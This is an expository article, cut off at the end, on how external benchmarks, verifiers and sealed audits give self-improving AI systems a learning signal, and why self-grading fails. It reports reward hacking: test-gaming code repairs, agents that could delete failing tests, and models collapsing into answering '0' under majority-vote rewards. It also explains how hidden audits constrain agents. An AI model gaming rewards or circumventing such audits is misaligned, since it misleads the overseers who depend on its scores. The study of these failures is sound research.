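# External benchmarks for self-learning machines: what makes them legitimate, who sets them and what they teach

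## External benchmarks and where they enter a learning system

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts at them. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems dates the practice in machine learning to the late 1950s, and for much of the time since then benchmarks have mainly been used to rank programs that people had built. They are also used in self-learning systems, which improve through their own experience, through data they generate themselves or by rewriting their own code, without a person correcting each step. Such a system needs a signal that distinguishes changes that improve it from changes that make it worse. An external benchmark provides that signal through tasks and a scoring rule that the system did not write and cannot change.

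The usual definition of machine learning includes such a measure. In *Machine Learning*, Mitchell (1997) says that a program learns if experience E makes it better at tasks T, according to a performance measure P. Lecture slides from Seoul National University, also titled *Machine Learning*, use checkers as an example. T is playing the game, E is practice games that the program plays against itself, and P is the percentage of games it wins against opponents.

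The program can generate its own experience (E), but whoever poses the problem sets the task (T) and the performance measure (P). Until T and P are fixed, there is no fact about whether the program has learned. If P changes from games won to games lost, the same month of practice counts as decline instead of progress. The definition allows a program to calculate its own score on P. But if it can also choose P during learning, a rising score is only weak evidence of improvement, which is the underlying problem with self-grading.

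### Tasks, a sample and a score

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, a statistical study of agents that modify themselves, give a notation that makes P precise. Let A be a system, meaning the whole of it: the model's parameters, and also the harness, the code around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Let Q be a probability distribution over tasks, the full range of work on which someone wants the system to do well. For a task W drawn from Q, the scoring rule s(A, W) returns a number between 0 and 1. The true performance of the system is its expected score:

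$$V(A) = \mathbb{E}_{W \sim Q}[s(A, W)]$$

Q normally contains far more tasks than anyone could run, so nobody observes V(A) directly. Instead, people run a finite sample, S = (W₁, …, Wₙ), and the benchmark score is the average of s over S. On a pass/fail benchmark, that average is the share of tasks passed.

The score can differ from V(A) by chance alone. Suppose a system's true pass rate is 60% and S contains 100 tasks drawn independently from Q. The standard error of the score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about five percentage points, so a three-point gain after a modification could easily be noise. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error falls to half a point.

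A larger sample does not help if S does not come from Q. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes a benchmark loaded with easy questions, on which two models look nearly tied even though they differ clearly on the harder mix of questions that the evaluator cares about. For their proofs, Sun and colleagues assume that S is a fresh sample from Q and plays no part in development. Ordinary practice is far from this. According to the Max Planck Institute's account, machine learning researchers put test sets on the internet, although statisticians had prescribed locking them in a vault.

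*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) always scores an agent on a task relative to a resource budget, such as a number of calls, an amount of computing time or a number of human interventions. Two agents that each pass 60% of tasks, one taking an hour per task and the other a minute, have the same V(A) only if the budget is left out of s.

### What the learner makes and what it receives

Self-play is the oldest of the three kinds of self-learning system covered here. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reported a program that learned, in eight or ten hours of machine-playing time, to play better than the person who wrote it. The program looked a few moves ahead and rated the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features. It played against itself using two copies, Alpha, which adjusted its weights after every move, and Beta, which kept the same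 weights for a whole game. At the end of each game, "a neutral portion of the program" determined which copy was ahead. If Alpha was ahead, Beta inherited its weights. If Alpha fell behind too often (usually three times), the program dropped Alpha's most heavily weighted feature and continued learning.

The program played its own games, set its own weights and selected which 16 features to use from a list of 38. Samuel supplied the list, the rules and a separate term for piece advantage that the program could not alter. He noted that if the sign of that term were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving pieces away. He regarded the sign as one of the instructions that defined the machine's task.

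The neutral judge ran on the same IBM 704 as the players, inside the same program. It was still external in the sense that matters, because nothing Alpha learned could change it.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, took more of the work inside. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started it from random play with no knowledge of the games except their rules. A neural network looks at a position and outputs a probability for each move, **p**, and a prediction of the final result, v. A search uses the network to explore continuations and arrives at improved move probabilities, **π**. The program plays both sides to the end, scores the final position by the rules as z (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win), and then adjusts the network to reduce

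$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the predicted result, v, towards the actual result, z. The second pulls the network's move probabilities, **p**, towards those of the search, **π**, and the last penalises large weights. AlphaZero produces v, **p** and **π** itself, and only z depends on something it did not make, the rules of the game. That was enough for it to learn to play well. Silver and colleagues then tested it against an outside opponent, the champion chess program Stockfish. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

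V(A) always refers to some Q, so the match supports a claim about chess and little else. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of the system for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well.

Games are an easy case because their rules define winning completely. Samuel listed definite rules among his reasons for choosing checkers and remarked that many problems of economic importance lack them. The second kind of system, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, is used for problems that fall between the two. Reinforcement learning is training that makes rewarded behaviour more probable. A language model writes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a programming task. A verifier, which is the program, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded, compares the final answer with a key or runs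 the code. The training procedure then raises the probability of the attempts that passed. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that a rule-based evaluator may produce the learning signal, but the agent's own behaviour produces the distribution of data it learns from. The problems, the key and the verifier are external, and so is the decision about which part of an answer to check. A verifier that checks only the final number gives full reward to a wrong argument that happens to reach the right number.

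The third kind of system rewrites its own code. Ren and colleagues describe an agent at time t as a pair, (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ is the model's parameters and Σ is the harness, which they call the scaffold. An agent of this kind edits Σ, which includes its prompts, memory, tools and the logic for choosing what to do next. Sun and colleagues use two current examples, SICA and DGM, as patterns for search in their experiments. Nearly everything in such a system is internal, including the procedure that proposes the next change, but the test that determines whether a change is kept is external.

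Earlier designs also relied on a standard from outside the system. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program of the 1980s, stored its problem-solving rules as objects it could modify, but according to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on its user, who read the output and pruned unproductive rules by hand. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design of 2003, can rewrite any part of itself, including its theorem prover, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected future reward, so it cannot justify any change unless a reward is defined.

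Two difficulties especially affect code-rewriting agents. First, an agent that edits files can edit any file it has permission to edit, so whether its benchmark is external depends on how someone has configured the computer. AlphaZero can't change the rules of chess because it can only output legal moves. The second difficulty concerns Q. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats recursive self-improvement as a task whose input is an AI system and whose output is a more capable successor. Each output becomes the next input, so the task distribution shifts at every step. The quality that matters is how well the successor can produce its own successor, but this shows only over a long horizon, and a fixed set of coding problems is a proxy for it.

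### Four uses of the same tests

Developers can use a benchmark at four points: to supply the reward during training, to choose which candidate system to keep, to set the standard a system must meet before deployment, and to produce the score they publish. These uses have different requirements, but developers often use the same set of tasks for all of them.

In an invented but ordinary case, a company is building an agent that repairs faults in software. The company has 200 tasks, each made up of real code with a known fault and some unit tests, which are short programs that run the code and check whether its output is correct. During training, the agent earns a reward whenever its repair passes the tests. The company then tries thirty versions of the harness and keeps the one that passes most often. Its rule is to ship no version with a pass rate below 60%, and when it ships the chosen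 version, it includes the pass rate in the announcement.

A score used for training has to give information about failures as well as successes. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design learning algorithms, was expected to be used for training, so it has a graded score rather than one that only rewards beating the baseline. Most submissions do not beat the baseline, and a reward of zero for all of them would give a learner no direction.

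Selecting among candidates only requires ranking them correctly. In AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, a new version replaced the old one as the generator of training games if it won by a margin of 55%, which required no outside opponent or absolute scale. A fixed pass mark for deployment is more demanding because the score itself must be accurate. According to the Max Planck Institute's account, the ranking of image recognition models on one dataset largely held on others, but their accuracy figures did not carry over even between similar datasets. A company that uses a fixed pass mark is therefore relying on benchmark scores, which are less reliable than the rankings.

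The size of a published gain also depends on how it is scaled. *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for self-improving systems, reports the fraction of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score that a system has closed. With a starting score s⁰ and a later score s, the gain on one benchmark is (s − s⁰)/(1 − s⁰), so a rise from 40% to 70% counts as 0.5, and so does a rise from 90% to 95%. The index is the mean gain over five benchmarks, weighted equally however few tasks each contains. Someone other than the system had to choose this scale and weighting, and both choices are defensible.

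If the company's tests for ten of the 200 tasks each try only a single input, a "repair" that only prints the expected output for that input will pass.

If the company used the tests only for its announcement, the damage would be limited. The agent would already be finished, the flaw could add at most ten passes, or five percentage points, and anyone who found it could rerun the remaining 190 tasks and correct the figure. Using the tests to select an agent is worse. Suppose one candidate makes 120 genuine repairs, while another makes 117 but also prints the expected output on five of the flawed tasks. They score 120 and 122, so the company keeps the second. Its score of 61% also clears the deployment bar, though its true rate is 58.5%. Among thirty candidates, this procedure systematically favours those that exploit the flaw.

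Training compounds the error because an attempt that passes by printing the answer earns the same reward as a genuine repair. The next round then contains more such attempts, which are rewarded in turn. In a code-rewriting agent, the promoted candidate also writes the candidates that follow it. Let the expected measured score of system A be V(A) + b(A), where b(A) is the part due to the flaw. Publishing the score doesn't change b(A). Selecting on the score favors systems with a large b(A), and training on it changes the system in ways that increase b(A).

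One bad test does not necessarily ruin a training run. In the example, 190 tasks still reward genuine repair, and their effect may well outweigh that of the flawed tasks. This can change late in training, when the agent already passes the tasks it can solve honestly and the remaining easy reward comes from the flawed ones.

A developer can reduce the exposure by giving each use its own items. Sun and colleagues did this in an experiment on a public dataset of forest types, in which a language model proposed changes to a classification program. They used 50,000 examples to fit the candidates, 20,000 to give the language model feedback, a further 2,000 or 10,000 to decide promotions, and another 50,000, kept out of the search entirely, to estimate whether the promoted versions were really better. This separation protects against luck and leakage, but it doesn't help if the same person wrote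 the tests for every set and made the same mistake in each.

### Proxies and reward hacking

The unit tests in the example are a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what someone wants. The company wants software that works, but no one can run software on every input it will receive. Samuel explained why proxies arise. If his program could look far enough ahead, he wrote, the only question would be whether it was still in the game. Since it could not, "we must substitute something else, say the piece ratio". Such a proxy is not a defect in itself, because having more pieces usually does go with winning, and Samuel's program learned a great deal from the piece ratio.

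Reward hacking is raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to indicate. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might make it print the output the test expects. Reward hacking doesn't require intent. A search procedure that tries enough variations will find the printed answer much as it finds a real repair, and will keep both. An agent that deleted the failing test would also be reward hacking, but its ability to do so would show that the benchmark was never external to it.

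Benchmark designers try to close such gaps through the scoring rule. *BOXBOX* (2026) scores agents on making existing software run faster, across 100 tasks. If it measured only speed, an agent could score well with a program that skips the work. The score is therefore the speedup over the original for correct submissions and zero for incorrect ones. This narrows the gap, but an agent can still score well if its program has errors that the correctness check misses.

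### A valid test and a rightful one

To call a benchmark legitimate can mean that it measures well. It can also mean that the person or body behind it was entitled to set it. Measurement legitimacy is a benchmark's fitness to support the conclusions people draw from its scores. Political legitimacy is the right to set a benchmark that binds or affects others. (What confers such a right is a matter of dispute among theories of authority.)

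A benchmark can be accurate even if its maker has no right to impose it. For example, a private firm might build an excellent test of school tutoring software, with fresh questions, consistent scoring, and results that predict how much pupils go on to learn. The firm might then announce that no system may enter a country's state schools without a pass, and use its ownership of the dominant supplier of classroom computers to block any system that fails. The scores would still be good evidence, but the firm would have no right to impose them on schools, pupils or rival developers, even if it improved the test.

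Suppose a country's education ministry, acting within its statutory powers and after proper consultation, adopts a test that scores tutoring systems by how many minutes pupils stay logged in. The ministry is entitled to set a test, but this one measures how well a system holds pupils' attention, and even a vote in parliament would not make it a measure of learning. A self-learning tutor that trains on it will get better at keeping children at the screen.

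Research on benchmark design has begun to separate these issues, though so far it has mostly addressed measurement and values. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) treat a benchmark as an incentive that one party sets for another. They trace the resulting loss of welfare to three properties of the benchmark's items: how well they match normative priorities, how readily developers can improve on them, and how much scores on them vary. They then audit the items of an existing language-model benchmark. They can estimate variance by running models, but they judge priorities by a "pro-worker" standard, and running models could not establish whether to adopt that standard or who should decide.

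That last question matters more for some uses of a benchmark than for others. A company that scores its own agent on its own tests and publishes the result imposes no requirement on anyone. Whoever sets a pass mark that others must meet plainly needs the authority to do so. The training reward is harder to judge, because it looks like a private engineering decision but shapes how the system will treat everyone who later deals with it, most of whom will never learn what the reward was.

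## Why a system cannot rely on grading itself

A developer could let a system set its own training reward instead of deciding who else should set it. This takes few resources, and people cannot write new tests as fast as an agent can rewrite its code. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* by giving language-model agents control of both the work and its grading.

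### Ten rounds of Atari

Each agent edited two files. One contained a policy, here a program that chooses the next action in an Atari game. The other contained the tests the agent used to judge that policy. A run started with a weak policy and a first set of tests and lasted ten rounds. In each round, the agent read its code and latest test results, then rewrote both files.

Guo and colleagues measured the policy's real performance separately and never showed the agent the result. They ran the policy that stood after round ten for 30 complete episodes and averaged the game scores. The hidden games also differed a little from what the agent could observe. For example, a game might repeat the policy's previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

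Seven models each wrote policies for five games. In all 35 cases, the model's final self-score was at least 0.70 out of 1, yet 15 of the final policies scored below random play. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a Seaquest policy that scored 1.00 on the model's own tests but zero in the game, where random play scored 68.4.

Six of the 15 policies were hardly worse than random play. They lost every point in Pong, for a score of −21, while random play averages −20.7. The other nine fell further below random play. The altered games also account for some of the gap, since a person who didn't know that actions might repeat could have written tests that missed the same problem. Still, software often meets conditions that its author did not foresee, and a self-score that doesn't account for them is a poor guide to whether to release the software.

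A system can wrongly give itself a passing grade without cheating. Suppose an agent mistakes another object on the screen for the ball. It will write a policy that moves the paddle towards that object, then a test that checks whether the paddle reaches it. The policy will pass the test while missing every ball.

Some agents never found a good policy, and others found one but lost it through later edits. In one Breakout run, the policy written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its pass rate on its own tests stayed near 100%.

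Making the agent's tests stricter can lower its scores. Guo and colleagues tried one rule that allowed the agent only to strengthen its tests, and another that required each new policy to beat a trivial baseline. On Breakout, each rule produced lower average scores than no rule for four of the six models. Under the first rule, an agent can still add many hard tests of the wrong thing. Under the second, a policy can pass even if it has lost most of what the previous version could do.

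### A limit on what visible evidence can settle

Guo and colleagues also state a limit that applies to any gate, meaning a rule for accepting or rejecting edits, that uses only evidence the agent can see. Let P₊ be the distribution of that evidence when an edit does no harm, and P₋ its distribution when an edit makes the policy worse. Let α be the probability that the gate rejects a harmless edit and β the probability that it accepts a harmful one. Then

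$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the evidence has the same distribution after harmless and harmful edits, and 1 if the evidence is always enough to tell them apart.

A gate accepts an edit when the evidence falls in some set A, so it accepts harmless edits with probability P₊(A) = 1 − α and harmful ones with probability P₋(A) = β. The difference, 1 − α − β, is at most TV, because TV is the largest such difference for any set. Therefore α + β ≥ 1 − TV.

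Suppose an agent's tests pass after 95% of harmless edits and 75% of harmful ones, and the gate's only evidence is whether they passed. The distance between the two pass rates is 0.2. If the gate accepts every edit that passes, it wrongly rejects 5% of the harmless edits and wrongly accepts 75% of the harmful ones, so the two error rates add up to 0.8. A different rule can trade one kind of error for the other, but no rule limited to this evidence can bring the sum below 0.8. At least one of the two rates must therefore be 0.4 or higher, compared with 0.5 for both if the gate tossed a coin.

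Errors of this size add up over a run. If an agent proposes five harmful edits and the gate has an independent 60% chance of stopping each one, it stops all five only about 8% of the time.

The bound leaves open how large the distance is, so it does not prove that self-grading fails. If an agent's visible evidence separated good edits from bad ones, its gate could have low error rates. The same inequality holds for external evidence, which helps only if it makes harmful edits easier to recognise. How much self-written tests reveal is an empirical question. In the Breakout run, the pass rate hardly moved when the policy lost more than half its score, which suggests that they can reveal very little. But the agent also sees its code and the full test output, so the distance may be larger than the pass rate alone implies.

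### The sealed audit

Guo and colleagues then added a sealed audit, an external test whose items and scores the learning system never sees. The agent goes on writing its own tests and can use them for debugging, but they no longer decide what it keeps. One round works as follows:

1. The agent submits a new policy and new tests, and the harness runs some basic validity checks on them.
2. The harness runs the agent's tests and logs the self-score.
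3. The harness plays hidden games with the current policy, which gets an audit score of b, and with the candidate, which gets c. These games do not overlap with the agent's tests or with the final evaluation.
4. The harness calculates an allowance for small losses, δ = max(δ_min, ρ|b|), where δ_min is a fixed minimum and ρ is a fraction of the current score. It accepts the candidate if c ≥ b − δ.
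5. The harness tells the agent only whether it accepted the candidate. After a rejection, both the old policy and the old tests stay in place.

The method depends on four conditions. The audit has to be external, or the agent could choose easy games for it. It has to be hidden, because an agent that saw the games could write a policy that works only on them. It has to return only accept or reject, since a numerical score would give the agent something new to optimize. Finally, the harness has to roll back a rejected candidate, because the audit only measures the loss.

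The allowance in step 4 blocks sudden losses but permits a slow decline. If ρ is 10%, for example, a policy that scores 18 can replace a current policy that scores 20. The harness then compares the next candidate with 18, so a score of 16.2 is enough, and five such replacements could lower the score from 20 to 11.8.

The sealed audit helped in a small comparison that Guo and colleagues ran on Breakout with four models. They allowed the same number of proposed edits in each condition so that extra search could not explain a difference. The mean final score was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with the audit, and the average loss between a run's best and final scores fell from 6.9 to 0.4.

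Most of that gain came from rollback, though. In a third condition, the harness also rolled back rejected edits, but it used the agent's own tests to decide which edits to reject. The mean final score was 13.9, so replacing those tests with the external audit added only 1.5 points in this comparison. A larger comparison, with three runs for each of six models, shows a wider gap for most models. For Google's Gemini-3-Flash, the averages were 13.4 with the agent's own tests and 30.0 with the audit. But that comparison did not equalise the number of proposals, and its results varied widely between runs. The evidence that rollback helps is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much the audit adds.

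Guo and colleagues tested secrecy separately by revealing the numerical audit scores to the agent after rejections. The average final score fell for five of the six models and did not change for the sixth. The largest drop was for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, from 35.1 to 12.7. Three runs per model are too few to estimate the effect precisely.

An audit can only protect what the agent has already found. Two models lost every point at Pong without the audit, and they lost every point with it too. The audit can also be wrong. In one longer run, it accepted a second policy whose audit score had risen from 12.7 to 14.2, although the score in the final evaluation fell from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates, and the run stayed at 13.8. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the audit is itself a proxy, based on a finite sample of games, and that the method works only as well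 as the audit ranks policies. (Repeated use weakens it further, since even one-bit answers carry some information.)

### A model that votes on its own answers

A language model can also grade itself without writing any tests or using an answer key. In majority-vote training, the model answers the same question many times, and the training procedure treats the most common answer as correct. Answers that match it earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0.

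Self-grading works surprisingly well for a while. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model separately on three sets of problems, sampling 32 answers to each problem and treating the most common answer as correct. With each set, the model's accuracy on separate competition problems peaked at about twice its level before training. On two of the sets, this majority voting did about as well as training with the true answers.

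The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. Test accuracy rose for roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while a model trained on the true answers kept improving. The self-assigned reward jumped at about the time accuracy fell. When Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs, they found essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer whatever the question.

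That outcome follows from the reward. If 20 of 32 sampled answers agree, the average reward for the question is 20/32, or 0.625, whether or not the 20 are right. If all 32 agree, it is 1. A model that gives the same answer to every question therefore gets the highest possible reward, and learning to do this may be easier than learning to solve hard problems. Early in training, agreement is a useful proxy for correctness because a model that can partly solve a problem tends to make scattered mistakes and converge on the right answer, but training on agreement weakens the link between agreement and correctness.

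Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, pointed out that a model could exploit majority voting by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, reported almost exactly this after training Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose model, on science questions with majority-vote rewards. By step 846, the model was answering 0 regardless of the problem and receiving the full reward of 1.0. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. On another question, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0.

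These outputs show that the model still worked out the right answers, but training had taught it to submit something else. A developer who watched only the reward would have seen a perfect score.

This collapse does not always happen. In the tests by Rahman and colleagues, models with extra mathematical training improved under majority voting, while the others failed, in some cases after temporary gains. Zhang and colleagues replaced the vote with a reward based on whether a model's intermediate steps point consistently towards its final answer. With this reward, a small Llama model scored 51.2% on a mathematics benchmark, against 51.8% for a standard method that used the true answers. The result shows that some internal signals are better than others. But the model being trained still produces every quantity in the reward, so a good result at the end of one run does not show what would happen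 with longer training.

One remedy that Shafayat and colleagues tried was to stop training at the right moment, which they could identify with true answers to just 1% of the DAPO problems. Another was to have the original model vote once, before training, and use those answers as a fixed key throughout. This kept training stable, and performance was comparable to that of the changing vote. The fixed key contained no information from outside the model, and many of its answers were presumably wrong. But the model could no longer change the key by changing its own behaviour, so answering 0 to everything would no longer earn a high reward. Taking away the model's control over the key was therefore enough to prevent the collapse.

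Training only on the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse, even when the problems were chosen by how strongly the model's answers agreed, without using any true answers. Self-grading can therefore last longer on material that the model already handles fairly well, which is also where it has the least room to improve.

### Why wrong votes can still train a model

The best evidence for majority voting came in October 2026, when Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, asked why it works at all, given that a vote can only return the answer a model already prefers. They attribute its success to the way training combines the gradients from a whole batch of questions, where each gradient is the direction in which one question would push the model's parameters. In their measurements at practical batch sizes, less than 1% of the change in the model's output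 on a question came from that question's own gradient, and the rest came from the other questions in the batch.

A wrong vote therefore does little damage unless other wrong votes push the same way. Let B be the number of questions in a batch and ε the share with a wrong majority answer. Let s_e be the typical size of the error that a wrong vote adds to a gradient, and s_g the typical size of a gradient calculated from the true answer. The terms ρ_e and ρ_g measure how far the errors, and the true gradients, point in a common direction. Wilson and colleagues show that the sideways error in the whole update, relative to the size of the true update, is R, where

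$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

Suppose a quarter of the votes are wrong, errors and gradients are the same size, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to a value they measured. If the errors have no common direction, ρ_e is 0, and R falls from 0.20 with 256 questions in the batch to 0.07 with 2,560, because the errors cancel while the useful part accumulates. If the errors are as closely aligned as the true gradients, R falls only from 0.30 to 0.26, so a larger batch barely helps.

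On five models, Wilson and colleagues found that majority-vote errors were about as unaligned as the effects of a random reward. After they corrected for sampling noise, the expected update from voting pointed in the same direction as the update from the true answers, within the margin of error. They also deliberately corrupted the true rewards and found that what the errors had in common mattered more than how many there were. Reversing about 20% of the rewards at random did not change the direction of the update, but reversing the same share according to response length lowered the cosine between the corrupted and true updates to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

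Results from one model's training run weaken the simple argument that a model cannot learn anything from its own votes. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest test problems. After 20 steps, it was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. The model had not trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from what it learned on others.

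But Wilson and colleagues say the result is local. They trained only one model, for a short time. On a 500-problem test, training with voting raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 0.747 to 0.772, while training with the true answers raised it to 0.845. The errors from successive steps also accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would.

The finding is compatible with the earlier collapses. Twenty steps of 256 questions come to 5,120 questions, fewer than the 6,400 to 9,600 after which the DAPO run by Shafayat and colleagues peaked, at 16 questions per step. Both studies found that voting works early on. A drift towards answering 0 also does not cancel out, because it pushes the model the same way on every question. Wilson and colleagues needed the true answers to find out whether a model's errors are aligned. Their criterion explains when self-grading is safe, but a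 system with only its own votes cannot use this method to check whether it meets the criterion.

### Evaluators that evolve with the agents

A system may also outgrow a fixed test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), first released in June, describes a design in which the evaluators improve along with the system. It contrasts this design with earlier code-rewriting systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose evaluation stays fixed outside the self-improvement loop.

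Iacob and colleagues' system keeps an archive of workspaces. Each contains agents that do a task, such as writing a scientific paper, evaluators that judge the results, and another agent that can edit the code of all of them. The search runs in periods called epochs. During each epoch, one frozen evaluator grades every task agent so that their scores are comparable. Meanwhile, the search develops rival evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, called the anchor. The anchor for paper reviewing is a set of papers with known accept or reject decisions, and the anchor for grading proofs is a set of Mathematical Olympiad solutions graded by people.

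At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the frozen evaluator only if it does better on the anchor. The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each one's accuracy, so 80 correct judgements out of 100 rank above 8 out of 10. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because those scores aren't comparable with scores from the new one.

If a system picks the evaluator, current or new, with the highest estimated accuracy on the anchor, and every estimate is within η of the true value, then a new evaluator can be at most 2η less accurate there than the one it replaces. With estimates accurate to within two percentage points, a replacement could lower accuracy by at most four points.

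The evaluators change, but the anchor and the code that runs the comparisons stay fixed. In Guo's experiment the outside check applied to every new policy, whereas here it applies to every new evaluator, which then judges the agents. This lets a system work on tasks that have no direct benchmark, such as writing a paper, as long as people have already judged enough examples of the same kind of work.

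Some of the results are good. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, where the search already had executable tests, adding an evolving code reviewer raised the share of held-out tasks solved from 75.0% to 82.1%. In paper writing, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by the best evolved writer and 21.8% of those by a writer from a search with a fixed evaluator. No human reviewed these papers, so the figures measure what AI reviewers accept, which may differ from what makes a paper good.

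In the proof-writing experiment, a panel of three AI graders gave the best evolved prover an average of 4.33 marks out of 7, against 4.07 for an existing system designed by people. One of the graders had evolved alongside the prover. Without that grader, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08, so the evolved prover's lead depended on a grader from the same process. Neither difference is statistically meaningful on its own.

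The anchor also shows only that an evaluator agrees with people about existing work, most of it by people, while the evaluator's job is to judge new work by an agent that is trying to satisfy it. Iacob and colleagues found that the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. To correct this, they collected AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The search then found a reviewer that accepted both kinds at similar rates and agreed with 80% of the known decisions. But nobody had checked whether the collected papers deserved rejection, so this part of the standard rested on the researchers' assumption that they did. It also made the reviewer somewhat less accurate on the anchor.

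### Where an outside signal can come from

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, survey the sources of reward for systems that learn with less and less human help. They describe, at the most autonomous extreme, an idealised loop in which the model, its rewards, its tasks and its environments all develop together. They warn that the parts of such a loop may adapt to one another while performance by independent criteria stalls or declines. A developer who wants an independent criterion can look mainly to formal checkers, people, other models and the environment.

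A formal checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. The learner cannot get an invalid proof accepted by making it persuasive, and checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding one. But someone has to write the statement to be proved. If a developer wants a correct sorting program and requires only a proof that its output is in order, a program that always returns an empty list will qualify. Few tasks outside mathematics and software have a formal statement.

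People can judge work even when no one can formalise the standards for it. But their time is limited, and Yang and colleagues note that judging becomes more expensive as a model's reasoning gets longer. People may also need a model's help to find mistakes in tasks at or beyond expert level, in which case part of the outside judgement comes from a model.

Another model can assess almost anything quickly. Its value as an outside source depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the learner, and two models trained on similar text may share many, as the lenient AI reviewers show. Wilson and colleagues also tested an off-the-shelf reward model, a model trained to score responses. The expected update it produced was close to the true one (cosine 0.982), but its errors had a common direction, so larger batches would not remove them. Guo and colleagues avoided the problem by using game scores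 for their audit instead of a model judge.

The remaining source is the environment. In 2025, David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton argued for rewards grounded in it. Yang and colleagues take from them the idea of an "Experience Era", in which a system's own experience becomes an increasingly important source of its abilities. Such rewards are attractive because an environment responds to what a system does, whatever the system or its developers expected. A program runs or crashes, and a bridge design holds its load or fails. A system can learn from these results even when nobody could have said beforehand which action was best.

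Grading a system by measured results removes the need for a person to judge each attempt, but someone still has to choose which result counts and how to measure it. Consider a heating system that earns a reward whenever a thermometer in the living room reads 20 degrees. The reading comes from the physical world, and the system cannot lower the target to 15 degrees. It can still earn the full reward by blowing warm air at the thermometer while the rest of the room stays cold.

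## What makes a benchmark score a valid measure

In the heating example, the thermometer reads correctly, but it is an error to conclude from the reading that the room is warm. Psychologists have long studied this kind of error because they infer traits that nobody can observe from test answers. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score reflects the ability or quality that people take it to measure.

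Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply the psychologists' methods to machine learning. They write the problem as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where M(F) stands for the scores of a set of models F, I for the conclusion someone wants to draw, and A for the assumptions that the conclusion needs. Whoever wants to claim I has to state it precisely, list the assumptions under which it follows, gather evidence for and against each one, and then cut the claim back to what the evidence supports. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the steps to the spans of a bridge, an image they take from the measurement theorist Michael Kane. One failing span can bring down the conclusion, however sound the others are.

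In the ImageNet challenge, models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Researchers used it to track progress in image recognition during the 2010s. A low error rate on the test photographs supports the claim that a model will also make few errors on other photographs collected in the same way, provided the test set is large, properly sampled and independent of the models. Claiming that the model will do well on other image datasets requires evidence from those datasets. Claiming that it is good at image recognition in general also requires an argument that the classes, the photographs and the scoring rule capture what recognising an image involves.

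The scoring rule is a weak point because it can reward worse guesses over better ones. About a fifth of the photographs have several plausible labels but only one official one, so the challenge counts an answer as correct if the official label is among the model's five guesses. For a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan get full credit, while standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, Irish terrier, mailbox and street sign get none, even if the photograph shows a dog on a street.

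For agents that write code or control robots, a benchmark score supports a claim about real use only if the verifier marks each attempt correctly, the tasks represent the work, success comes from the intended ability instead of a shortcut, and that ability carries over outside the benchmark.

### Errors in the marking

Let e be the share of tasks with faulty marking, p the share of the sound tasks that a system solves, and q the share of the faulty tasks on which it gets a pass. Its measured score is

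$$m = (1-e)\,p + e\,q$$

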